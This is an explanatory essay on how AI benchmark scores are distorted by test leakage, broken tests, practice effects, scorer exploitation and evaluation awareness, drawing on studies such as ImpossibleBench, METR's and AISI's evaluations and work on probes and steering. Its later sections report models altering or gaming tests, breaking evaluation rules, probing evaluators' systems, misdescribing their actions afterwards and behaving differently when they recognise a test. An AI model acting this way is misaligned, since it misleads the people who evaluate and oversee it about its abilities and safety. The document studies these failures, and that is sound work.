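Several recent comparisons found no such drop. *Test of Time* (2025) used mathematics and physics questions spread over 26 months, and accuracy didn't consistently fall after the cut-off. *InteractBench* (2026) found only gradual changes on programming problems for models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items from after their cut-off as on earlier ones, though GPT-5.4 had only three later items.

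These results are less informative about leaks in popular benchmarks. *Test of Time* used questions synthesised for the study, so their exact wording was unlikely to be online in either period. A flat line suggests that models can handle new questions, but they may still have memorised GSM8K.

Two other studies did find a difference. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), three models did better on competitions held before their training cut-offs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14% higher on them. But some competitions showed mixed or opposite effects, and a competition can easily be harder one year than the next.

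The effect was larger in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which asked models to forecast events. Their accuracy was between 5 and 26 percentage points higher on questions whose outcome was known before the cut-off. The models' ranking on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with their ranking on the 94 clean ones, although some of that disagreement would arise by chance with so few questions. Forecasting questions are unusually easy to contaminate because any newspaper article about the event contains the answer, whereas the answer to a new arithmetic problem usually appears only alongside the problem.

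A time split also needs models from before and after the benchmark was published. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to compare 12 models on 11 benchmarks this way. For 9 of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions. They then tried 69 models, but the few too old to have seen the questions were also much weaker, so the comparison couldn't separate memorisation from ability.

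The computer scientist Ehud Reiter points out in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that models with web search can look up even test questions written after their training cut-off. He cites a study in which some models' scores fell by 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test data.

### Writing the test again

Another approach is to write a second test like the first, keep it off the web and compare the scores. The best-known example is GSM1k, a test modelled on GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned it for the data company Scale AI and describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

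The researchers asked people to write problems with the same mix of short and long calculations as GSM8K. The writers produced 2,108 problems without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded those where the two answers differed. After another quality check, they selected 1,205 problems so that the answers were about as large as in GSM8K.

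To check that the new problems matched the old ones, the researchers showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and offered a reward for spotting the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless did worse on the new test. The first version of the paper reported drops in accuracy of up to 13%, and the revised version reported drops of up to 8%. Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size. But even these models could do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems, although its accuracy was 6% lower on them.

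The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not GSM8K had leaked, or that their developers had been more careful. They prefer the first explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected only that model from leaks. A model that can solve 95% of such problems without a leak can gain at most 5 points from one, so a small drop in a leading model's score is weak evidence that its training data was clean.

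Leakage also didn't fully explain the drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned that text a fairly low probability. Scores hardly dropped for the Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or used GSM8K scores to choose between versions of a model. A parallel test will detect leakage or either of these practices, but it can't distinguish between them.

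GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers promised to publish its problems by June 2025, and once published, they can end up in training data like any others.

*CoEval* (2026) reports a parallel test in which the researchers leaked the questions deliberately. They trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It then answered all of them correctly, but only 74% of 100 fresh ones. Before this training, it had scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones, so the public questions were already about 10 points easier. Subtracting this from the new 26-point gap leaves about 16 points that came from memorisation. The score on the fresh questions also rose by 21 points, so training on the leaked questions had also improved the model's ability to answer new ones.

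### Changing the wording or the task

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Xiao and Cheng compared models' answers to the original and paraphrased versions of questions from four benchmarks. They first tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. That training widened the gap between results on the two versions by about 19 percentage points on average, while training on legitimate data didn't widen it.

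Paraphrasing can make a question harder, though. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even models that had not been trained on the test questions did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases, so the researchers had to subtract this effect. The method also missed models trained on the paraphrases, but testing with newly written questions did detect them.

They then applied it to 47 public models from families that are now old, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. The rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Leakage may have been spread evenly across the models, or there may have been little of it, since either would leave the ranking almost unchanged. This result is consistent with ERNIE's fall from first to last, because ERNIE had memorised far more than its rivals.

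Methods for detecting test questions in training data can give very different results on the same benchmark. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that earlier studies of overlapping text had flagged all seven models on the multilingual benchmark Flores, while a comparison with paraphrases flagged only 1.2% of model-language pairs. Both results could be right if the text was in the training data but didn't help the models answer.

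A stronger variation is to change what the task requires. The benchmark MaxxBench makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, and to the tests that check them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports its own run of MaxxBench, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memory, narrow practice and extra difficulty may all contribute to these drops, and separating their effects would require a comparable model known never to have seen the original tasks.

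### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Until early 2026, developers commonly used SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could fix software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug that programmers have already fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. It must change the code to pass hidden tests, some of which the original programmers wrote to check their fix.

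OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed the faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress.

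OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. For example, one problem requires a program to read a certain kind of annotation in code. Its tests fail any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that the original programmer happened to use but that is not in the description. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One set of tests checks the fixes for three faults, although only one is in the description. The remaining 7 had other faults.

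The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model often failed. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

These flawed tests lower scores because they reject good work, whereas leaked tests raise them. A flaw can also increase the advantage that a leak gives. If a solution can pass only by using a name that the problem description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage over one that is merely good at programming.

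OpenAI found an example in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. These were worth about 6 percentage points of the total score. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might also know that, but the task is supposed to take place before the setting existed.

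OpenAI looked for leaks more widely by having GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). GPT-5 had the original fix and up to 15 turns to get each model to reveal details, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix when given part of one description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a problem and its fix from little more than an identification number.

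This is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the problems or their solutions. It doesn't show how much the scores were inflated, because OpenAI published only selected examples and didn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised. The published figures therefore don't fully support OpenAI's claim that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

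### The replacement

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from public and private code. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in these tasks, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had first flagged 286 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed broken tasks.

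Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that demand details missing from the instructions. But some tests checked too little, which raises scores by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers considered inadequate checking the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, or about 69.

A model can still pass a "broken" task. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Only 69 of the broken tasks had a test that checked too little as their main fault, so at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with some other main fault. It could have passed those through good guesses, luck or memory.

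OpenAI carried out both audits. It sells coding models and chooses which benchmarks to advertise them with, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But it published worked examples from the first audit that anyone can check, and it criticised a benchmark it had helped to create and then its own recommendation.

### Practice without a leak

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as using knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices openly. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

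The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the gap almost disappeared. Training only older models this way produced a gap much like the original one, which supports the idea that such training had caused the original gap.

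The researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, to find out whether the newer models had memorised MMLU. In the standard version, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, without showing it a list of options, and take the most probable. In the new version, the prompt lists all four options and the model picks a letter, as in MMLU.

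| Test and format | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with options | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, without options | 0.8 | Not given |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, without options | 0.1 | Not given |
| ARC, with options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, without options | 1.2 | Not given |
| HellaSwag, with options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The gap appeared only when the models had to pick a letter, though the questions were the same. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. The newer models' advantage seems to have come from being better at multiple-choice tests rather than from greater knowledge.

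Equal practice also changes which models look best. The Qwen 1.5 family had been well ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia, but after the adjustment all three performed about equally well for the amount of computation used to train them. The method requires training every model again, which outsiders often can't do with a company's private models. It also doesn't measure how good a model is as sold. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that people rarely use base models without adapting them first.

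### Whether practising is gaming

A learner who practises every manoeuvre in a thorough driving test becomes a better driver. Similarly, if a benchmark covers the quantity of interest thoroughly, practising for it improves the model and isn't gaming. Developers would have little use for benchmarks if they weren't allowed to work on the weaknesses revealed.

The case against practice is strongest when the benchmark covers only part of what the evaluator wants to measure. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, but practice at picking answer letters raised models' scores while hardly changing what they knew. That meets the definition of gaming, even if the developers only wanted their models to follow instructions better. The same gain would be a real improvement to someone who needed a model to sit multiple-choice exams.

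The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model mathematics. If so, the newer models really had been better at mathematics, and equal practice closed the gap by improving the older ones. Testing the models on mathematics in an unfamiliar form would help to settle this. If practice raises those scores too, it has improved the models' mathematics as well as their GSM8K scores.

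Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider practice acceptable, or at least impossible to prevent. They compare it with training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there, and the organisers didn't ban such training, so it became common. The comparison is a good argument that equal practice makes a contest fair, but a fair contest can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a coach choosing runners for a race at sea level would have needed results from lower altitudes.

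### How much of a score is leakage

The sceptics Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that models do well on benchmarks because their training data contains much of the material used to score them. They cite a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting this contamination reliable in all circumstances. They accept that not every high score is contaminated, but say that contamination can rarely be ruled out.

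The last point is correct, and all the methods above have gaps. But leakage doesn't necessarily account for most of a score. If it did, models should do very badly on new questions, and they usually don't. The worst drop on GSM1k was 8%. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost about 16 points on the altered programming tasks but still solved 68% of them. Memory of the original code could have helped, but the agents had to meet new requirements and pass new tests.

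Landgrebe and Smith also point out that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while similar models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the Pro tasks were harder. The best score on Pro's public tasks has since risen to 80.3%, so the low early scores didn't mark a limit on what models could do. But the rise is weaker evidence of ability than it appears, because the tasks were public throughout and many are broken.

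An unsolved problem would be a cleaner test, since there is no solution to leak into the training data. A model that solved one could still have drawn on published methods, as mathematicians do. To judge the model's ability, readers would also need to know how many problems it had tried.

Landgrebe and Smith mainly argue that no model can cope with the open-ended situations people deal with, and better protection against leaks wouldn't settle whether they are right. A fresh set of programming tasks shows whether a model can solve tasks it hasn't seen, but not whether it could run a software project for a year with users who change their minds.

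## Models that recognise a test or exploit its scoring

Writing new programming tasks stops a model from answering from memory, but it may still exploit the scoring rule by passing the checks without doing the work (*scorer exploitation*). A model may also pick up signs that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*).

In both cases the model itself responds to the procedure, whereas a developer who announces the best of 27 scores or trains a model on leaked questions inflates the result himself. The developer also decides what training rewards and how hard to look for exploitation. Reiter thinks developers have little reason to look hard, because companies treat benchmarks as marketing and good scores raise their valuations even if academics doubt the scores.

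### How training rewards the score

Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the score usually depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. The score does not reflect how the code passed, so training reinforces exploiting the tests as much as solving the task.

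A model is most likely to learn to exploit the scoring from tasks at the edge of its ability, because exploits make up a larger share of the attempts that training reinforces. Suppose that on a hard task 2% of a model's attempts solve the problem and 4% pass by exploiting the tests. Two thirds of the reinforced attempts are then exploits. If 80% of attempts on an easy task solve the problem and 4% exploit the tests, the share is about 5%.

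*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for this effect in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, the model answers customers' questions and is told to send each customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, partly with reinforcement learning. The second model exploited the scoring more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in the settings without programming and 301% in those with it, which fits the theory, because much of the training consisted of programming and mathematics.

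Part of the increase may reflect only greater ability. The researchers note that some earlier models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to get a chance to exploit them.

### Tests that no honest answer can pass

When a model passes a test, it is often hard to tell whether it did the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making the task impossible. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short, difficult problems from another programming benchmark, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a test might require the answer 5 when the correct answer is 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5.

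The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. They therefore counted every pass as exploitation. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also checked that the original programmers' fix failed the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones and 2.9% (3 of 103) of the one-off short problems. The 76% may overstate how often it cheated, because OpenAI's audit found that some SWE-bench tests check details the description leaves out. If the altered test changed such a detail, a model could read the test, adopt the new detail and pass without contradicting the description. Checking that the original fix failed the altered test wouldn't reveal this. The 54% is more reliable, since a program can't return two different results for the same input without cheating.

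Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions on the conflicting tasks. The table gives the share that each model passed.

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| SWE-bench, looser instructions | 66% | Not given | 55% |
| SWE-bench, strict, with a way to stop early | 9% | 12% | Much smaller effect |
| Short problems, looser instructions | 92% | Over 85% | Not given |
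| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% | Not given |

A model could end the task at once by submitting a phrase that asked for a human. Without this phrase, a model that failed received the test results and had to continue. Allowing several submissions raised the average exploitation rate across all the models from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

Hiding the tests reduced exploitation almost to zero, which fits the definition of gaming, since nobody can game a rule they cannot foresee. It also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, presumably because programmers use tests to find errors in their code. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored those scores and stopped some of the exploitation. This restriction worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly relied on changing the tests.

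In ImpossibleBench, models exploited the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard ones. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a model exploits a task that it could have done honestly. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where honest success is possible, exploitation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a shortcut in each of 89 realistic tasks so that a program can detect whether the model took it.

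When a test has no planted shortcut or impossible task, evaluators have to look for exploits by reading the record of what the model did, or by having another model read it. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as monitors on runs known to be exploits. The monitors caught 86–89% of the exploits on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Some of the missed exploits came with a plausible explanation, such as a need to stay compatible with older software.

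### One model, three time horizons

An evaluator who catches an exploit still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, faced this decision in June when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

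Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 12 hours. It solves four, exploits the scoring on four and fails two. If the evaluator counts the exploits as failures, the model's success rate is 40% and its time horizon is probably below 12 hours. Dropping the exploits raises the rate to four out of six, or 67%, and counting them as successes raises it to 80%. Either rate would put the time horizon above 12 hours.

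METR detected a higher rate of exploitation in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Under its usual rule, which counts exploits as failures, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding the exploits raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

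If METR caught every exploit, the model's performance without exploits would lie between the first and last estimates, since it might have solved none of the exploited tasks honestly, or all of them. Dropping the exploits assumes that the exploited tasks were like the others, but they included several of the most informative long tasks, which were left with no data.

The best way to score an exploit depends on what is being measured. Someone who wants software written within the rules should count it as a failure. METR wanted to know whether the model was dangerously capable, and counting exploits as failures could hide an ability that the model has. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though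 METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Models from more than one company try to exploit tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on computer-security tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined area. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five sometimes broke the rules while trying to find it. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates include attempts that failed, and the automatic monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. AISI also reviews its published evaluations by hand and knows of no exploit that inflated those results.

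More capable models did not try to cheat more often in AISI's tests, but Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did. The comparisons covered only five and eight models, so neither pattern is well established. One of AISI's tasks was accidentally impossible, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

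### Whether it is cheating

METR and AISI call this behaviour cheating, a word that usually implies knowingly breaking a rule. METR defines it only by what the model does, and AISI says its use of the word doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues prefer "specification gaming", which requires only that an action scores well and that the developers or users didn't intend it. Reiter argues that a learning system will do what people call cheating whenever that is the most effective way to get the reward.

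Experiments that varied the instructions offer some evidence about intent. The loosest instructions in ImpossibleBench told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so a model that passed the tests obeyed one order and disobeyed the other, and calling that cheating would be harsh. But GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the short problems whose tests conflicted with the description when the researchers removed the order to pass the tests.

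The strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate on those problems to 1%, so it could notice the contradictions and stop. Much of its earlier exploitation may have come from treating a pass as what the user wanted. This explanation works less well for the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 still passed 54% under strict instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that forbidding an exploit made it much less common but didn't eliminate it.

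AISI found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, then took it. These cases come closest to knowing violations, but it is hard to tell how typical they were. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cases. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes as allowed.

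A score gained by exploiting a test is equally misleading whether or not the exploitation is intentional. A depression rater who adds a point out of sympathy likewise distorts a trial without meaning to. Intent does matter for predicting what the model will do elsewhere and for choosing a remedy. Clear instructions have so far only reduced exploitation, whereas they would end it if it were only a misunderstanding.

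### Signs that a model recognises a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, first reported the best-known figures on evaluation awareness in September 2025. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), the figures come from one stretch of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. The researchers gave successive versions of the model tests of *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning identified an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

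The training included no alignment tests, so the model wasn't just recognising tests it had practised on. On capability tests, the model never identified an alignment test in its reasoning. The 20.6% therefore applies to one kind of test and one model partway through training, and is not a general rate for o3.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted a broader category that they call *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how something outside the scenario will score or monitor the model. It includes reasoning about how a test is scored as well as recognising that it is a test. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. In one scenario it rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge how it is scored, for example by concluding that an alignment test rewards obedience when it actually rewards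 refusing a dangerous order.

These counts include only what the model writes down. Researchers can instead ask a model whether a conversation is a test, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while it was working. To find recognition that a model doesn't state, researchers look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

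Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In one pair, the first prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the second that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for the second prompt in each pair from those for the first, then averaged the differences to get a direction, *v*. A new prompt with activations *a* has the score *a* · *v*, which is higher when the activations are more like those for a real user. This method is called a *probe*.

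The researchers then tried the probe on questions from an honesty test and messages from ordinary conversations. Given one of each, picked at random, a useless probe would put them in the right order half the time. In all six models, the probe did so more than 70% of the time at the model's best layer (layers are the stages in which a model processes text). Choosing the best layer after seeing the results overstates the probe's accuracy, just as reporting only the best of ten outcomes overstates a treatment's effect in a trial, though random directions did worse than the probe. Test questions also differ from ordinary messages in style, so the probe may partly detect exam-like wording.

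Heidari and colleagues also had another language model check the answers for signs of test awareness. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe barely predicted which answers would contain such signs, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer, about what random directions gave. Neither a low rate of stated awareness nor a high probe score is therefore good evidence of whether a model has recognised a test.

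### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. If its successor recognises 60% of the tests but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 5.2%. The successor looks safer, but it would do just as much harm in real use.

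Researchers test for such an effect by *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a direction such as *v* in the model's activations as it runs. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing awareness in such experiments made covert harmful behaviour more common and that inserting awareness made it less common. A study by AISI and the company Goodfire, summarised by Bharadwaj, found that newer open models state more often that they are in a test, and that this inflates measured safety. However, Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made one model return empty answers, so a change in behaviour under steering may have some cause other than awareness.

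Other results conflict with these. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no consistent relationship between metagaming and misconduct. Between the late training version of o3 and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7% in a scenario about falsifying records. In a scenario that gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether metagaming really fell or the model only stopped writing it down.

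The effect may also depend on what the model infers from the test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an example in which steering a model towards awareness of being tested made it comply with a harmful request it had refused, apparently because nothing real was at stake. In another example, steering away from awareness had the same result. A safety test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, much as a recruiter's guesses can bias a trial's result in either direction.

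Models vary widely in how often they state that they are being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so at a rate below 5% in every condition. A forum review, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, gives a rate of 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such statements in most open models, and reports that implausible tasks, rather than unrealistic settings, trigger awareness.

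Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside organisation declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the results would have been unreliable, given how often the model stated that it was being tested.

### Emissions tests and observed patients

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a similar case. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an official emissions test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test results were accurate for the conditions of the test but did not reflect emissions in normal driving.

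Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the code that made the cars behave differently during emissions tests, and investigators could find it in the software. The cheating was closer to a developer's choice than to anything the car did. In a language model, training can produce such a difference without anyone programming it, and researchers have to infer it from probes and statistics. A model may also recognise one test and miss the next, whereas a car either detects the test or doesn't. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust on the road, but the behaviour that worries AI evaluators may be rare in real use and happen in private conversations.

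The *Hawthorne effect* occurs when people behave differently because researchers are watching them. It is named after a factory near Chicago where workers in the 1920s supposedly became more productive during a series of experiments. Economists who later reanalysed the surviving data on factory lighting found only faint signs of the effect. In a drug trial, patients may take their tablets more reliably when a nurse will ask about them.

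Patients know they are in a trial because they agreed to take part, while a model has to infer from the task that it is being tested. If researchers in a trial watch both groups equally closely, observation should change both by about the same amount, and the difference between them will still be a fair estimate of the drug's effect in people under observation. But two language models can take the same test and recognise it at different rates, as in the example of the model and its successor, so the comparison between them can be wrong as well as the individual scores.

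## Random and secret measurement as a defence

An experimenter who knows a good deal about her subjects can sometimes get a more accurate result by choosing who gets the treatment than by assigning it at random. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2016) illustrates this in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* with four people who scored 0, 1, 2 and 3 on an earlier measurement. Each person's outcome is that score, plus 1 if they get the treatment, plus random variation with a variance of 1. The experimenter treats some of them and estimates the effect as the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups.

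If she treats the people who scored 1 and 2, both groups start with an average of 1.5, and the expected squared error of her estimate is 1, all of it from the random variation. If she treats the people who scored 2 and 3, their group starts 2 points ahead, and the expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. Picking at random from the six possible splits into equal-sized groups gives an expected squared error of 2.7. Treating one person at random from the lower pair and one from the upper pair reduces it to 1.5, which is still higher than the 1 she gets by choosing a balanced split.

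The expected error of a randomised design is a weighted average of the expected errors of the assignments it might produce. An average can't be lower than its lowest component, so some fixed assignment must do at least as well as randomising. To find it, the experimenter needs a *prior*, a description of how she expects outcomes to depend on what she has recorded about her subjects. If several assignments tie for best, she loses nothing by picking among them at random, and Kasy recommends doing so. If she has recorded nothing, all equal splits tie, and ordinary randomisation is as good as any other method.

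Kasy assumes that the experimenter has already gathered her subjects, so nobody can choose whom to enrol based on which treatment comes next. When patients arrive one at a time, a recruiter who can predict the assignment changes who ends up in each group. The error then depends on how predictable the design was, and the averaging argument no longer applies. In a footnote, Kasy suggests that if someone might tamper with the earlier measurements, a final coin flip should decide which group gets the treatment. Anyone who had secretly put the healthier people in one group would then be as likely to hurt the treatment's results as to help them.

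### A sceptical audience

Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, explain why researchers randomise even when nobody can tamper with anything. Their researcher runs a trial and then decides whether everyone should get the treatment. She wants to make the right decision by her own lights, but she also has to satisfy an audience with other beliefs, such as a drug regulator or a journal's referees. She maximises

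λ × (expected success rate under her own beliefs) + (1 − λ) × (expected success rate under the least favourable beliefs in the audience)

If λ is 1, she ignores the audience and Kasy's argument applies. If λ is lower, a fixed design can fail badly. Suppose a trial has 100 patients, no two alike, and each gets either a tablet or a placebo. Under any fixed assignment, at least 50 patients don't get one of the treatments, say the tablet. A sceptic may believe that the tablet would cure either all of those patients or none of them, with equal probability, and that everyone else has an even chance of recovery whatever they take.

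This sceptic learns nothing from the trial, however precise its results, because the patients who matter never got the tablet. In the sceptic's view, a researcher who knew the truth would cure 62.5% of patients on average, while one who has to guess will cure 50%. A bigger trial with a fixed assignment doesn't help, since the sceptic can always point to the half who missed the tablet. If the researcher randomises, the sceptic has to name the 50 patients before the draw, and about 25 of them will then get the tablet. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, unlike any fixed design, a randomised trial has a loss that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

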